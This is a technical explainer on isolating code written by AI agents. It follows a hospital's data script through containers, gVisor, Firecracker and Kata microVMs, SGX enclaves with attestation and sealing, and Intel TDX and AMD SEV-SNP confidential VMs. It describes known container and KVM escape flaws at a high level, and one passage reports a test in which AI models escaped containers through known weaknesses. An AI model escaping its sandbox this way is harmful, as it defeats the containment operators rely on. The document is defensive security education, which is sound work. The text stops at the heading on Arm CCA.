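Each flaw could lead to a full escape. The third remained after an incomplete fix for a 2019 flaw, according to Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025). The new fix took more than 20 patches, which runc's developers released in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3.

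An attacker could use these flaws only by starting a container with specially prepared mounts. The hospital's script could not have done this, because it would have been running in a container that the agent operator set up. An agent that downloads unknown images could have started such a container. So could an agent that writes its own Dockerfiles, the instructions from which Docker builds images, because Dockerfiles can specify mounts too.

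Reeves and colleagues examined 59 vulnerabilities in 11 container runtimes, published from 2016 to March 2021. They found nine public exploits that escaped from a container, and in all nine some part of the host had become accessible inside it. In one, a container could overwrite the host's copy of runc, so the attacker's code ran the next time someone started a container. User namespaces stopped seven of the nine because they left the container's root user with no rights to the exposed part of the host.

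### Misconfiguration

An administrator can also expose the host through misconfiguration, even if the software has no flaws. Some administrators mount Docker's control socket into a container so that a program there can start other containers. That program can also use the socket to start a container with full access to the host. A writable mount of a system folder or the `--privileged` option is similarly dangerous. Misconfiguration is the easiest of the three causes of escape to rule out in advance. Podala Narasimha recommends Kubernetes' "restricted" security standard, which rejects privileged containers and mounts of host folders before they start.

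Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes a test by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute in which leading AI models escaped from containers through known weaknesses of this sort but failed at the kernel-level tasks.

### The dispute over unprivileged user namespaces

User namespaces protected hosts from several of the runtime flaws above. Sarai lists them among the remedies for the first two runc flaws, provided the host's root user is not mapped into the container. The developers of LXC, an older container system, regard any container without a user namespace as fundamentally insecure, so they do not treat escapes from such containers as security bugs.

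The drawback is that an ordinary user who creates a user namespace can reach kernel code that was once open only to root, such as the code that configures networks. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-71066* (2026) describes a memory error in the code that schedules network packets. An attacker could trigger it only with permission to create user and network namespaces. On Red Hat's systems, turning off unprivileged user namespaces also blocked Dirty Frag.

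Red Hat warns that turning them off may break sandboxed browsers, applications packaged with Flatpak and rootless containers, which an ordinary user can start without root. But rootless containers are also the remedy Sarai recommends for the third runc flaw. An administrator could therefore have received opposite advice for a runtime flaw and a kernel flaw within six months.

Ubuntu has used a compromise by default since version 24.04. A program without a suitable AppArmor profile can still create a user namespace but gets no capabilities in it. Programs that need those capabilities, such as browsers, have profiles that allow them. Supporters can point out that this prevents unknown programs from reaching much of the kernel's networking code while browsers keep their sandboxes.

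Critics object that the list of exceptions is hard to maintain and easy to misuse. A sandbox built on bubblewrap fails on such a system until someone adds a profile for it. In 2025 the security company Qualys reported three ways around the restriction, each using a program that already had an exception. Canonical regarded them as gaps in an extra layer of defence. The restriction also does not protect against flaws like Copy Fail, which an ordinary user could exploit without a namespace.

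Specifying who creates the namespace resolves much of the disagreement. Docker's background service runs as root and can create one for the hospital's script, and the default seccomp filter then prevents the script from creating more. The script then has fewer rights on the host and no new route into the kernel. The choice is harder on a developer's laptop, where an ordinary user starts the sandbox. Allowing only the sandbox program to create namespaces seems better than allowing every program or none.

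### gVisor answers the calls in user space

Even with these measures, agent code still makes its system calls to the host's kernel. Google's gVisor puts a second kernel between the two. Its main part, the Sentry, is an ordinary host process that does much of a Linux kernel's work. It is written in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors behind kernel exploits.

Suppose that the agent operator runs the hospital's script under gVisor, with the upload folder again mounted at `/data`. The script opens `admissions.csv`.

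1. The C library makes the `openat` call as before. In gVisor's default mode, a seccomp filter tells the host kernel to skip the call and send a signal instead, which passes control to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry copies the path from the script's memory and looks it up in its own table of mounts. It also checks the file's permissions against the script's user ID.
3. The file is on the host, so a host process has to open it. In gVisor's original design, the Sentry asks a helper process, the Gofer, to open the file and pass it back. In newer versions the Sentry can open it directly, but only within folders that the Gofer gave it at the start.
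4. The host kernel handles this second request like one from any other confined process. It applies the filter, namespaces and user ID of the Sentry or the Gofer.
5. The Sentry gives the script a file descriptor from its own table. When the script reads from the file, those calls go to the Sentry as well.

If the script makes a call that the Sentry doesn't support, it gets an error and the host kernel never carries out the call. If the script exploits a flaw in the Sentry, it gains only the Sentry's narrow rights on the host. To control the host, it would then need to exploit a flaw in the host kernel that it can reach through the few calls the Sentry is allowed to make.

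### MicroVMs run a guest kernel

A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own Linux kernel and few emulated devices. Firecracker, which Amazon developed, is a virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that creates a virtual machine and emulates its devices. It relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that operates the processor's virtualization hardware. Prasakis reports that Amazon's Lambda service and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox use Firecracker.

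Firecracker has no shared folders, so the agent operator first has to put the patient file on a virtual disk. On the host, this disk is one large file.

1. The script makes the `openat` call, and the processor switches to the guest kernel. The host takes no part in this.
2. The guest kernel looks up the path and checks the permissions, along with any seccomp filter or AppArmor profile that the operator has set up in the guest.
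3. If the guest kernel already has the necessary disk blocks in memory, it returns a file descriptor and the call is complete.
4. Otherwise it places a request for certain numbered blocks in a queue that it shares with Firecracker. Firecracker reads them from the disk file and copies them into the guest's memory.

The host receives disk requests as block numbers, without file names, so an AppArmor profile on the host cannot protect the keys in `/data/keys` from the script. The guest kernel can protect them, but an exploit like Copy Fail may also work on that kernel, and would then make the script root inside the microVM. The agent operator should keep the keys off the virtual disk.

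Kata Containers makes microVMs usable with ordinary container tools. It runs each Kubernetes pod (a group of related containers) in a virtual machine with its own kernel. It can use Firecracker or another monitor, and with some monitors it can share a host folder with the virtual machine. When the script opens a file in that folder, the guest kernel does its own checks and then sends an open request to a server process on the host.

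| Sandbox | What answers the script's call | What the script could attack on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Host kernel | The code behind every call the filter allows |
| gVisor | The Sentry | The Sentry, then the host kernel through the Sentry's own calls |
| Firecracker | Guest kernel | KVM, Firecracker's imitated devices, and the host's disk and network code |
| Kata Containers | Guest kernel | KVM, the chosen monitor, the host's network code and any file-sharing server |

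The sandbox software has flaws of its own. Reeves and colleagues counted three published vulnerabilities in gVisor, one of them critical, and five in Kata. Docker had 19, but it was far more widely used, so the counts don't establish which is safer.

### How much of the host kernel remains exposed

PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999), published in October 2026, was a host-kernel flaw that could be exploited from inside a virtual machine. It was in the network code that handles packets from a guest. The host kernel completed the packets' checksums according to the guest's instructions without checking those instructions thoroughly, so a guest could read parts of the host's memory.

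Researcher Paulos Yibelo found the flaw, which dated back to 2008, through the cloud company Vercel's contest to break out of its sandbox. He read about 32 bytes of host memory per packet on Vercel's live systems, according to Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel*. Linux's developers have fixed the flaw, but the developer responsible called the change an additional safeguard and plans a fuller check of what guests send.

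Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* goes too far in claiming that these virtual machines "were never truly isolated". Yibelo says that he could also change kernel memory, but he did so in a laboratory set-up. The attack also depends on packets that the host's network code processes, and a microVM with no network interface cannot send any. Still, a guest with a network connection depends on the host kernel's network code even if KVM has no flaws.

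Few people have measured how much of the host kernel each design uses. *Measuring container security* (Edge, 2018) describes an early attempt by James Bottomley of IBM to quantify common claims about containers and virtual machines. In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020), Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift recorded which parts of the host kernel's code ran under Linux containers, gVisor and Firecracker. Both gVisor and Firecracker caused substantially more kernel code to run than ordinary Linux processes did. gVisor used largely the same code as Linux containers, but used it with different frequency.

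This finding weakens the claim that a second kernel keeps agent code away from the host kernel. It doesn't refute the security argument, because the study measured which code ran during normal work, not what an attacker could make it do. In a container, the script chooses the arguments of each call to the host kernel, whereas under gVisor the Sentry chooses them. An attacker who has not taken over the Sentry can influence those arguments only indirectly, although in PwnEscape indirect influence was enough.

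The extra kernel also slows programs down. Podala Narasimha notes that gVisor slows programs that make many system calls, but he reports no measurements. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young and colleagues, 2019) found that simple system calls were at least 2.2 times slower under gVisor, and that opening and closing a file on a mounted folder was 216 times slower. gVisor's developers have since replaced the mechanisms for intercepting calls and opening files, so current versions should be faster. A script that opens one file and then calculates for a minute would hardly be affected, but installing a library with thousands of small files could take much longer.

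A microVM adds more overhead at startup than while running, because the guest kernel handles most system calls. Firecracker's specification allows at most 125 milliseconds from the start command to the guest's first program, and about 5 megabytes of memory on top of what the guest uses. Agents that need a new sandbox for each session can avoid the startup delay by using a pool of sandboxes that have already started, as in Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox project.

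### The host can still read everything

gVisor, Firecracker and Kata all protect the host from the script, and none of them protects the script from the host. Under gVisor, the script and the Sentry are both host processes, whose memory the host kernel can read. A Firecracker guest's memory is part of the Firecracker process, so the host kernel can read that too. It can also change the script's code or the contents of the virtual disk. Once the script has loaded the patient records, an administrator at the cloud operator can copy them from any of these sandboxes as easily as from an ordinary container.

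## How an SGX enclave excludes the host kernel

Intel's SGX lets a program make part of its memory inaccessible to the host kernel. This part, called the enclave, sits inside an ordinary process much as a shared library does, and the kernel can still access the rest of the process's memory. The programmer decides what goes in the enclave. Costan and Devadas give the example of a cloud service for confidential medical images. The enclave holds the code that decrypts the images, processes them and encrypts the results. The code that receives and stores the encrypted uploads stays outside. The hospital's analysis could be divided the same way, with patient records arriving encrypted and only the enclave receiving the key.

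### Protected memory and its table of owners

The computer's firmware reserves a continuous range of physical memory for SGX. The processor prevents ordinary programs, the kernel, the hypervisor and attached devices from accessing this range. On the processors that Costan and Devadas describe, a forbidden write has no effect and a forbidden read returns only 1 bits.

Most of what an enclave needs is in the enclave page cache, a pool of 4-kilobyte pages inside this range. The processor keeps a table with one entry for each page.

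| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Valid | Whether the page is in use |
| Owner | The one enclave that the page belongs to |
| Type | Code and data, or SGX's own bookkeeping |
| Address | The virtual address at which the enclave must use the page |
| Permissions | Whether the enclave may read, write or execute the page |
| Blocked | Whether the kernel is moving the page out of protected memory |

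The host kernel still assigns the pages, but it must use special instructions that check the table first. If the kernel tries to assign one page to two enclaves, the second assignment fails. Because a page has only one owner, two enclaves cannot share protected memory and must exchange data through ordinary memory.

### Building and measuring an enclave

The kernel also loads the enclave, using four instructions.

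1. `ECREATE` turns a free page into the enclave's control structure, which holds its size, its settings and its measurement. No software can access this page, not even the enclave's own code.
2. `EADD` copies a page from ordinary memory into protected memory and fills in its table entry. The kernel repeats this for every page of code and data.
3. `EEXTEND` adds 256 bytes of a page's contents to the measurement, so a whole page takes 16 of these instructions.
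4. `EINIT` completes the measurement and makes the enclave ready to run. After that, `EADD` and `EEXTEND` no longer work on it.

The measurement, called MRENCLAVE, is a SHA-256 hash of this whole procedure. Each of the first three instructions feeds a block of data into the hash.

```
ECREATE  name, size of the register save areas, enclave size
EADD     name, page position, page type and permissions
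EEXTEND  name, chunk position, 256 bytes of contents
```

With ‖ for joining blocks end to end, an enclave's measurement is

`MRENCLAVE = SHA-256(create ‖ add₁ ‖ extend₁,₁ ‖ … ‖ extend₁,₁₆ ‖ add₂ ‖ …)`

The `EADD` block is 64 bytes long and each of the 16 `EEXTEND` blocks is 320 bytes, so a 4,096-byte page adds 5,184 bytes to the hash input. The kernel can load different code, leave out a page or load the pages in a different order, but the hash will then differ from the one the enclave's author published.

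`EEXTEND` hashes positions as well as contents, so a malicious loader can't swap pages without changing the measurement. Suppose one page prints an error message and another discloses a result after a successful password check. If the loader swapped them, a wrong password would lead to disclosure. If `EEXTEND` hashed only the contents, the loader could still produce the correct hash by measuring the pages in their original order. Positions are relative to the start of the enclave, so the kernel can place the enclave anywhere in the process without changing its measurement.

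`EADD` records a page's position and permissions, but not its contents, in the enclave's measurement, so a loader can replace any code that the author's tools did not also measure with `EEXTEND`. The measurement also omits the enclave's settings, including a debug flag that lets outside software read and change most of the enclave's memory. Anyone relying on an enclave has to check that flag separately.

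The kernel copies the enclave's initial pages from ordinary memory, so it can read everything in them. The agent operator therefore cannot include the hospital's decryption key in those pages. The key has to arrive after `EINIT`, over an encrypted connection.

In the original design, `EINIT` also required a token from the Launch Enclave, a program by Intel that approved other companies' enclaves. Costan and Devadas objected that the kernel sees every page it loads and can refuse to execute `EINIT`, so a computer's owner can enforce any launch policy without Intel's help. They concluded that Intel's approval was useful only for enforcing a policy against the owner's interests, and pointed to Intel patents that describe a licensing scheme. Intel later let other companies supply the Launch Enclave on processors with Flexible Launch Control, according to Gramine's *Introduction to SGX*, a guide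 from an open-source project for running Linux programs in enclaves.

### Entry, exit and interruption

Code elsewhere in the process enters the enclave with the `EENTER` instruction. The processor jumps to an entry point that the enclave's author chose, so the caller cannot skip a security check by jumping past it. System calls protect the kernel in the same way, but `EENTER` does not raise the privilege level, so enclave code runs in ring 3 like any application. It can read the rest of the process's memory, but the rest of the process cannot read the enclave's memory.

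The enclave's code returns by executing `EEXIT`. This instruction leaves most registers unchanged, so the code has to clear any secrets from them first.

An interrupt gives the enclave's code no chance to clear the registers. If a timer goes off while the hospital's script is comparing two discharge dates, the kernel's interrupt handler would normally find those dates in the registers. With SGX, the processor saves the registers to an area inside the enclave, overwrites them with fixed values and leaves the enclave before the handler runs. When the handler finishes, code outside the enclave executes `ERESUME`, which restores the saved registers, and the script continues.

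A page fault interrupts the enclave when it needs a page that the kernel has moved elsewhere. The processor gives the kernel the page's address so that it can fetch the page, but hides the position within the page. The kernel can therefore still track which pages an enclave uses, which is one of several side channels that SGX leaves open.

### What the processor checks on a memory access

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses with page tables. The kernel writes these tables, even for an enclave, so SGX checks the result of each translation to stop a malicious kernel from using them to attack the enclave. For code running outside an enclave, the resulting address must not fall in the protected range. For code inside one, the processor checks the translation against the table of page owners.

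| What the kernel tries | Why it fails |
|---|---|
| Map an enclave address to ordinary memory, which the kernel can read | Every address in the enclave's own range must lead to protected memory |
| Map it to a page of another enclave | The table names a different owner |
| Exchange two pages of the same enclave | Each page works only at its recorded address |
| Make the enclave's code writable | The table's permissions still apply |
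| Make the enclave run code from ordinary memory | The processor does not execute code outside the enclave's range while in the enclave |

Repeating these checks for every access would be slow. The processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer. According to the Intel patents that Costan and Devadas analysed, the checks happen only when a new translation enters this cache. The processor empties the cache on every enclave entry and exit, so ordinary code cannot reuse a translation that the processor approved for the enclave. Emptying the cache also makes entering and leaving an enclave slow.

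### Encryption of memory outside the chip

SGX also encrypts enclave memory, but the access checks don't depend on that encryption. The memory encryption engine sits between the processor's caches and the memory chips, so data in the caches is unencrypted and only the access checks keep the kernel away from it. Encryption protects against an attacker who reads the memory chips or the wires that lead to them.

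An attacker with that kind of access could also change the encrypted data or replay it by putting back an old copy that was valid when the processor wrote it. The first generation of SGX detected both with a Merkle tree, in which each piece of data has a check value, groups of check values have their own check values, and so on up to a single root. An old copy doesn't match the current values above it.

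Intel removed the integrity tree when it moved SGX to server processors. Ice Lake servers have no integrity protection for enclave memory, according to Gramine. Sapphire Rapids servers store a 28-bit check value with each cache line, the small block of data that the processor moves to or from memory at one time. A random change has about a one in 268 million chance of passing the check, but an attacker can keep trying. An attacker can also replay an old line together with its old check value.

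Either attack requires hardware between the processor and the memory, so the script, other tenants and a remote administrator can't carry it out. The cloud operator could, because it owns the building and the machine. In this respect, the hospital gets a weaker guarantee from a new server than from an old desktop computer. In return, protected memory can now be almost as large as the owner likes, compared with between 64 and 128 megabytes on the Skylake generation.

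### What the kernel keeps

The kernel goes on managing the machine, and SGX restricts only what it can learn or change along the way.

| Task | What the kernel can still do | What the processor prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Pause the enclave or never resume it | Reading or changing its registers |
| Page tables | Take a page away from the enclave | Mapping a page to the wrong place |
| Loading | Refuse to load the enclave, or load a different one | Giving the altered enclave the original's measurement |
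| Swapping | Move pages to ordinary memory and then to disk | Reading or altering them, or restoring an old copy |
| Input and output | Carry out, delay or drop any request | Nothing |

The kernel can swap an enclave's pages without being able to read them. To free a page, the kernel first blocks it and interrupts every processor core running the enclave, which removes old address translations. The `EWB` instruction then encrypts the page and writes it to ordinary memory with a check value. It also generates an 8-byte number unique to this copy and stores that number in protected memory. When the kernel brings the page back, the processor checks the data against the number and rejects any older copy. This protection does not depend on the Merkle tree.

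The enclave's code has to protect its own input and output. The kernel operates the disk and the network card, so the code must encrypt whatever it sends out and check whatever comes in.

A cloud operator cannot inspect an enclave's memory, so a malicious program could hide there from antivirus software that scans memory for known patterns. Costan and Devadas accept that such scanners would fail, but argue that an enclave adds no new way to attack the host. Its code runs in ring 3 and needs the kernel for all input and output, so the host can watch and filter its requests, and seccomp applies as it does to any process. The kernel can also interrupt an enclave that takes too much processor time or memory. These controls address the risk of direct damage to the host, but if the enclave's traffic is encrypted, the operator can see that it is sending something but not what.

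### From a local report to the hospital's key

Before the hospital releases its key, it needs evidence that the right enclave is running on a real SGX processor. Remote attestation provides this evidence as a signed statement. The hospital and the enclave combine attestation with a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret over a connection that others can read. Both sides know a public number *g*, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public prime.

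1. The hospital's computer picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ* to the enclave.
2. The enclave's code picks its own secret *b* and calculates *gᵇ*. It then executes `EREPORT`, which produces a local report with the enclave's measurement, the identity of its author, its settings and the version of the processor's security software. A 64-byte field is free for a message, and the code fills it with a hash of *gᵃ* and *gᵇ*.
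3. The processor adds a check value to the report, made with a key for one particular recipient. The recipient is the Quoting Enclave, a signing program that Intel provides and that runs on the same machine. The kernel may carry the report there, but it cannot forge one. The processor derives the key from a secret in the chip and the recipient's measurement, so only the Quoting Enclave can obtain it.
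4. The Quoting Enclave verifies the check value and replaces it with a digital signature. The signed report is called a quote. Intel put this step in software because the original signature scheme was too complex for the processor's internal code.
5. The hospital checks that the signature leads back to a certificate from Intel, that the measurement is the expected one, that the debug flag is off, that no component is out of date and that the message matches *gᵃ* and *gᵇ*.
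6. Both sides calculate *gᵃᵇ*, the hospital as (*gᵇ*)*ᵃ* and the enclave as (*gᵃ*)*ᵇ*. The hospital uses the result to encrypt the key for the patient records and sends it. The kernel has seen *gᵃ* and *gᵇ*, but nobody knows a practical way to calculate *gᵃᵇ* from those two alone.

The message in the second step ties the quote to the connection. Without it, the cloud operator could start the genuine enclave, obtain a valid quote and send it to the hospital with the operator's own *gᵇ*. The hospital would then encrypt the records' key in a form the operator could decrypt.

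Intel has changed how verifiers trace a quote's signature back to the company. Under the older scheme, EPID, a processor signed as an anonymous member of a group, and anyone checking a quote had to contact Intel each time. Servers now use Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), in which a helper enclave on the server periodically fetches certificates and lists of revoked keys from Intel. Cloud providers usually store copies, so the hospital can check a quote against those without contacting Intel each time.

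The hospital no longer depends on the host's kernel, the hypervisor or the cloud operator's administrators to keep the records secret. It now depends on the following parties.

- Intel designed the processor, wrote its internal code, put a secret into each chip and issues the certificates. It also decides which versions count as out of date. If Intel's signing keys leaked, an attacker could sign quotes for enclaves that don't exist.
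- The agent operator wrote the program in the enclave. A quote identifies that program but doesn't vouch for its behaviour.
- The authors of the Python interpreter and of every library inside the enclave could each have left a flaw that exposes the records.
- Whoever reviewed the source code and calculated the expected measurement, together with the tools used to build the enclave, determines what the hospital compares the quote with.
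- The cloud operator has to run the enclave at all and, on newer servers, must not tamper with the memory hardware.
- The hospital's own IT staff run the computer that checks the quote and holds the original key.

### Sealing the key for the next run

An enclave loses its memory when it stops or the machine restarts. To avoid a new attestation every time, its code can seal the hospital's key, which means encrypting it for storage on the host's disk. The `EGETKEY` instruction supplies the sealing key, which the processor derives from the enclave's identity and secrets in the chip, so the key is the same after a restart. Costan and Devadas infer from Intel's documents that one of those secrets originates in the chip, so Intel has no copy and cannot derive the sealing key. A different server cannot derive it either, so if the cloud operator moves the analysis to another machine, the hospital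 has to attest the enclave there.

The enclave's code can tie the sealed key to either of two identities, the enclave's measurement or its author's signing key. If it uses the measurement, only an identical enclave on the same processor can recover the sealed key, so an enclave with even one corrected line of code cannot. If it uses the signing key, a later version of the same product can recover it too. Version numbers prevent an older release with a known flaw from reading what a newer one sealed.

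The second choice is convenient for updates, but it requires the hospital to trust the agent operator. The operator could, without the hospital's approval, sign a new version that unseals the records' key and prints it. A hospital that wants to approve each version should insist on the measurement and confirm in the source code that the enclave uses it.

Sealing doesn't prevent replay, because the kernel can return an old sealed file in place of the latest one. This does no harm if the file holds a decryption key that never changes, but it could reset a sealed count of someone's queries to zero.

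### The file-open call from an enclave

Enclave code cannot make system calls. Intel tells developers to have it call a routine in the unprotected part of the program, which then makes the system call. Suppose the hospital's script runs in an enclave, and the enclave's process runs in the Docker container described earlier. The script opens `/data/admissions.csv`, which is now encrypted.

1. Python calls the C library inside the enclave. The library copies the path into ordinary memory, where the kernel can read it.
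2. The library clears the registers and executes `EEXIT`. The processor empties its cache of translations and continues outside the enclave.
3. Ordinary code in the same process makes the `openat` call. The kernel treats it like a call from any other process, so the seccomp filter, the mount namespace, the file permissions and the AppArmor profile all apply.
4. The kernel returns a file descriptor. The outside code executes `EENTER`, and the library copies the number into the enclave, checks it and passes it to Python.
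5. To read the file, the script leaves the enclave again. The kernel puts encrypted bytes in a buffer in ordinary memory. The library copies them into the enclave, checks that nobody has changed them and decrypts them with the hospital's key.

The kernel can observe the file's name, its size and the time of each read, but none of the patient records. It can also return false results. In Intel's example, an attacker drops a request to save data and reports that the write succeeded.

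Leaving and re-entering an enclave takes time. *SCONE* (Arnautov, Trach and colleagues, 2016) measured how often a test program could call `pwrite`, which writes data at a given position in a file. The rate from an enclave built with Intel's standard tools was about a tenth of the rate outside an enclave. Crossing the boundary caused most of the slowdown for small writes, while copying data between the enclave and ordinary memory limited the rate for large ones.

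### Running ordinary programs in an enclave

Intel expects developers to split a program and keep the enclave small, because less code usually has fewer flaws. Few people want to split an existing database this way, and a Python interpreter has no obvious place to split it. Several projects instead put the whole program in an enclave and add software to handle its system calls.

Haven used a library operating system, which provides an operating system's services as a library in the program's own process. Like Sentry, gVisor's second kernel, the library answers the program's calls, but it runs inside the enclave and protects the program from the host. Baumann and colleagues ran unmodified copies of the database SQL Server and the web server Apache this way on Windows. The library handled most requests itself and needed only 22 different calls to the host, which gave the host few places to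 return a false answer. But it brought millions of lines of code into the enclave, and a flaw in any of them could expose the data.

Arnautov and colleagues tried the same approach on Linux before rejecting it. They ran three programs on a library version of the Linux kernel, without SGX, and on ordinary Linux. The table gives each result from the library version as a multiple of the result on ordinary Linux.

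| Program | Trusted code | Calls to the host | Throughput | Delay per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redis (in-memory database) | 6.9× | under 0.1× | 0.6× | 2.6× |
| NGINX (web server) | 5.7× | 0.3× | 0.8× | 4.5× |
| SQLite (file database) | 3.8× | 3.1× | 0.3× | 4.2× |

SQLite made more calls to the host because the library kernel split its file operations into smaller pieces. The researchers acknowledge that this test system was unoptimised, and they were arguing for a different design, so the slowdown is weak evidence of how a mature product would perform. The growth in trusted code is harder to avoid, since it comes from including an operating system.

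The SCONE system puts only a C library and some protective code in the enclave and passes system calls to the host. It encrypts data written to files and decrypts data read from them, and does the same for network connections. To avoid leaving the enclave for every call, it places requests in ordinary memory for threads outside the enclave to carry out, while the thread inside works on another task. Apache, Redis, NGINX and the cache server Memcached reached between 0.6 and 1.2 times their normal throughput, and code size increased by 0.6 to 2 times.

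The two designs rest on different assumptions about where flaws are more likely. Haven includes a large amount of trusted code to keep its interface to the host narrow. SCONE has less trusted code, but the host answers many more kinds of request, and SCONE encrypts only data that passes through files and connections. The library kernel ran without SGX and SCONE ran with it, so the measurements don't show which design is faster or harder to break.

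Gramine follows Haven's approach, with a library operating system for Linux programs. It is the natural candidate for Python, because the interpreter relies heavily on its operating system. Python loads libraries while it runs, but the first generation of SGX required developers to link all the enclave's code in advance. A package installer may start other programs, which the 2016 version of SCONE did not support because it lacked `fork` and `exec`, the calls for creating a process and running a new program in it.

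Newer processors remove some of the difficulty. The original SGX fixed an enclave's memory at launch, so a developer had to guess how much a script would need. SGX2, the current version, can add memory and change its permissions while the enclave runs. Newer processors also have more protected memory. On a Skylake processor, an interpreter with a statistics library and a large table of admissions could easily have exceeded the 128 megabytes available, forcing the kernel to swap encrypted pages in and out.

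These SCONE figures are for servers, not Python. As under gVisor, the hospital's script would lose little time to system calls, but installing the statistics library would lose much more. The agent operator should install the library when building the enclave, which also includes the library's code in the measurement. The measurement can't include the script, because the agent writes it after launch.

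### Where SGX is available

Intel dropped SGX from its desktop and laptop processors around 2022 but kept it in its server line. According to Gramine, most widely used Intel server processors supported SGX2 by March 2024. Older personal computers still have SGX, but Gramine advises against relying on them because they lack security updates against side channels. An agent operator who wants an enclave therefore has to rent or buy a server, and a developer who runs a coding agent on a recent laptop cannot use SGX.

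## Confidential virtual machines and GPUs

An agent starts shells, installs packages, writes temporary files and launches other programs, and its language model usually runs on a graphics processor (GPU). Running this software in an SGX enclave takes a library operating system and a lot of adaptation, and the enclave cannot extend to the GPU's memory. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) gives the agent an ordinary Linux system. The guest kernel and the hypervisor need special support, but applications don't. According to *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's design, a web server that already runs in a cloud virtual machine can move to a CVM without being recompiled.

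Forough and colleagues recommend SGX for small, sensitive parts of an agent, such as the code that handles its access keys, and confidential virtual machines (CVMs) for whole agent services. Omega, one of the more complete agent systems in their survey, combines AMD's CVMs with NVIDIA GPUs.

### Two sets of page tables

A virtual machine's memory addresses go through two translations. The guest kernel's page tables turn a program's virtual address into a guest address, which the guest kernel uses as a physical address. The nested page tables then turn the guest address into a location in the memory chips. On an ordinary cloud machine, the hypervisor writes the nested tables, so it can read any guest page and redirect a guest address to a different page at any time.

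Encrypting the guest's memory with a key that the hypervisor lacks stops the hypervisor from reading the contents, but it could still swap one encrypted page for another or restore an old copy. To prevent this, Intel takes the nested page tables for private memory away from the hypervisor, while AMD leaves them with the hypervisor and has the processor check the result of each translation.

### Intel TDX

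Intel calls a CVM a trust domain, and its CVM technology is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The TDX module, a program signed by Intel, sits between the hypervisor and the guest. It runs in its own processor mode, in a reserved range of memory that the hypervisor cannot access. The hypervisor calls some of the module's functions with the `SEAMCALL` instruction, and the guest calls others with `TDCALL`. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes how a guest receives a page of private memory.

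1. The hypervisor chooses a free page and passes its address to the module.
2. The module checks the page against its own records and enters it in the guest's private page table.
3. The guest accepts the page and can then use it.

The guest exchanges data with the host through shared memory, which has a separate page table. TDX does not protect anything the guest puts there.

The processor encrypts each guest's private memory with a different key. It also stores an owner bit with every 64-byte line of memory. Writes to private memory set the bit, and all other writes clear it. If the hypervisor reads a line whose bit is set, it gets only zeros. If it overwrites the line, the processor detects the change when the guest next reads the line. An attacker with direct access to the memory chips could change both the data and the bit, so Intel offers an additional cryptographic check. This check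 does not stop such an attacker from restoring an old copy of the memory.

TDX still depends on SGX for remote attestation. The TDX module produces the measurements, but an SGX enclave from Intel signs them, so SGX remains in the trusted computing base.

Version 1.5 of the Intel TDX module added live migration, which moves a running guest to another machine, and partitioning, which allows further virtual machines inside a trust domain. These changes added 34,862 lines of code, according to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026), a joint review by Google and Intel. Migration lets a cloud operator repair a server without interrupting the hospital's analysis, but the hospital then depends on the migration code.

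### AMD SEV-SNP

AMD built its confidential virtual machines in stages. Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) encrypted a guest's memory, and SEV-ES also encrypted its registers whenever the hypervisor took over. For both, AMD assumed the hypervisor was "benign but vulnerable". For SEV-SNP (Secure Nested Paging), AMD (2020) assumed a malicious hypervisor and added protection against changes to memory.

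The AMD Secure Processor, a small Arm processor on the same chip, generates the guests' keys, launches and measures the guests, and signs their attestation reports. It runs its own firmware, and the hypervisor cannot read its memory. During ordinary memory accesses, the memory controller encrypts the data and the main processor checks who owns each page, without involving the Secure Processor.

For this check the processor uses the reverse map table, which works like SGX's table of page owners but covers all the memory that virtual machines may use. Each 4-kilobyte page has a 16-byte entry, so the table takes up about 4 gigabytes per terabyte of memory covered. The entry records which guest owns the page, the guest address at which it must appear and whether the guest has accepted it. Only the owner can write to a page, which stops the hypervisor from corrupting it or restoring an old copy.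 The recorded address stops the hypervisor from mapping two guest pages to one physical page.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) traces an attempt to move a memory page. Suppose the hospital's script keeps its count of returning patients in guest page 500, which occupies physical page 9000.

1. The hypervisor assigns physical page 9100 to the guest, also as guest page 500. The instruction for this, `RMPUPDATE`, always marks the new page as not yet accepted.
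2. The hypervisor changes its nested page tables so that guest page 500 leads to physical page 9100.
3. The script reads its count. The processor looks up page 9100 and finds the right guest and the right address but no acceptance, so it raises an exception inside the guest.
4. The guest kernel has already accepted page 500 once, so it knows that the hypervisor has interfered, and it should stop.

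This protection depends on a correct guest kernel. If the kernel accepted page 500 a second time, the hypervisor could switch freely between the two physical pages.

#### Privilege levels inside the guest

SEV-SNP can also divide the guest itself. Each virtual processor runs at one of four VM privilege levels (VMPLs), from 0, the most privileged, to 3. These levels are independent of the processor's rings, so a guest kernel in ring 0 may run at VMPL2. The reverse map table holds separate read, write and execute rights for each level. When the guest accepts a page, only VMPL0 has access to it, and code at any level can pass rights only to less privileged levels.

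A tenant can run a small program called the secure VM service module at VMPL0 and keep secrets there that the guest kernel cannot read. Tenants often use the module to run a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that records what a computer has loaded. In *PS-UIE* (2026), such a virtual TPM signs evidence about what happens in the guest after launch. This evidence could cover the agent's script, which the launch measurement does not include. The hospital would then know which script ran, but not whether it was harmless.

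Many guests have no service module, and their kernel runs at VMPL0. An attacker who takes over that kernel controls everything in the guest. Forough and colleagues consider TDX weaker than SGX at separating functions inside the boundary, but the partitioning in TDX 1.5 now lets tenants separate them.

### Arm CCA

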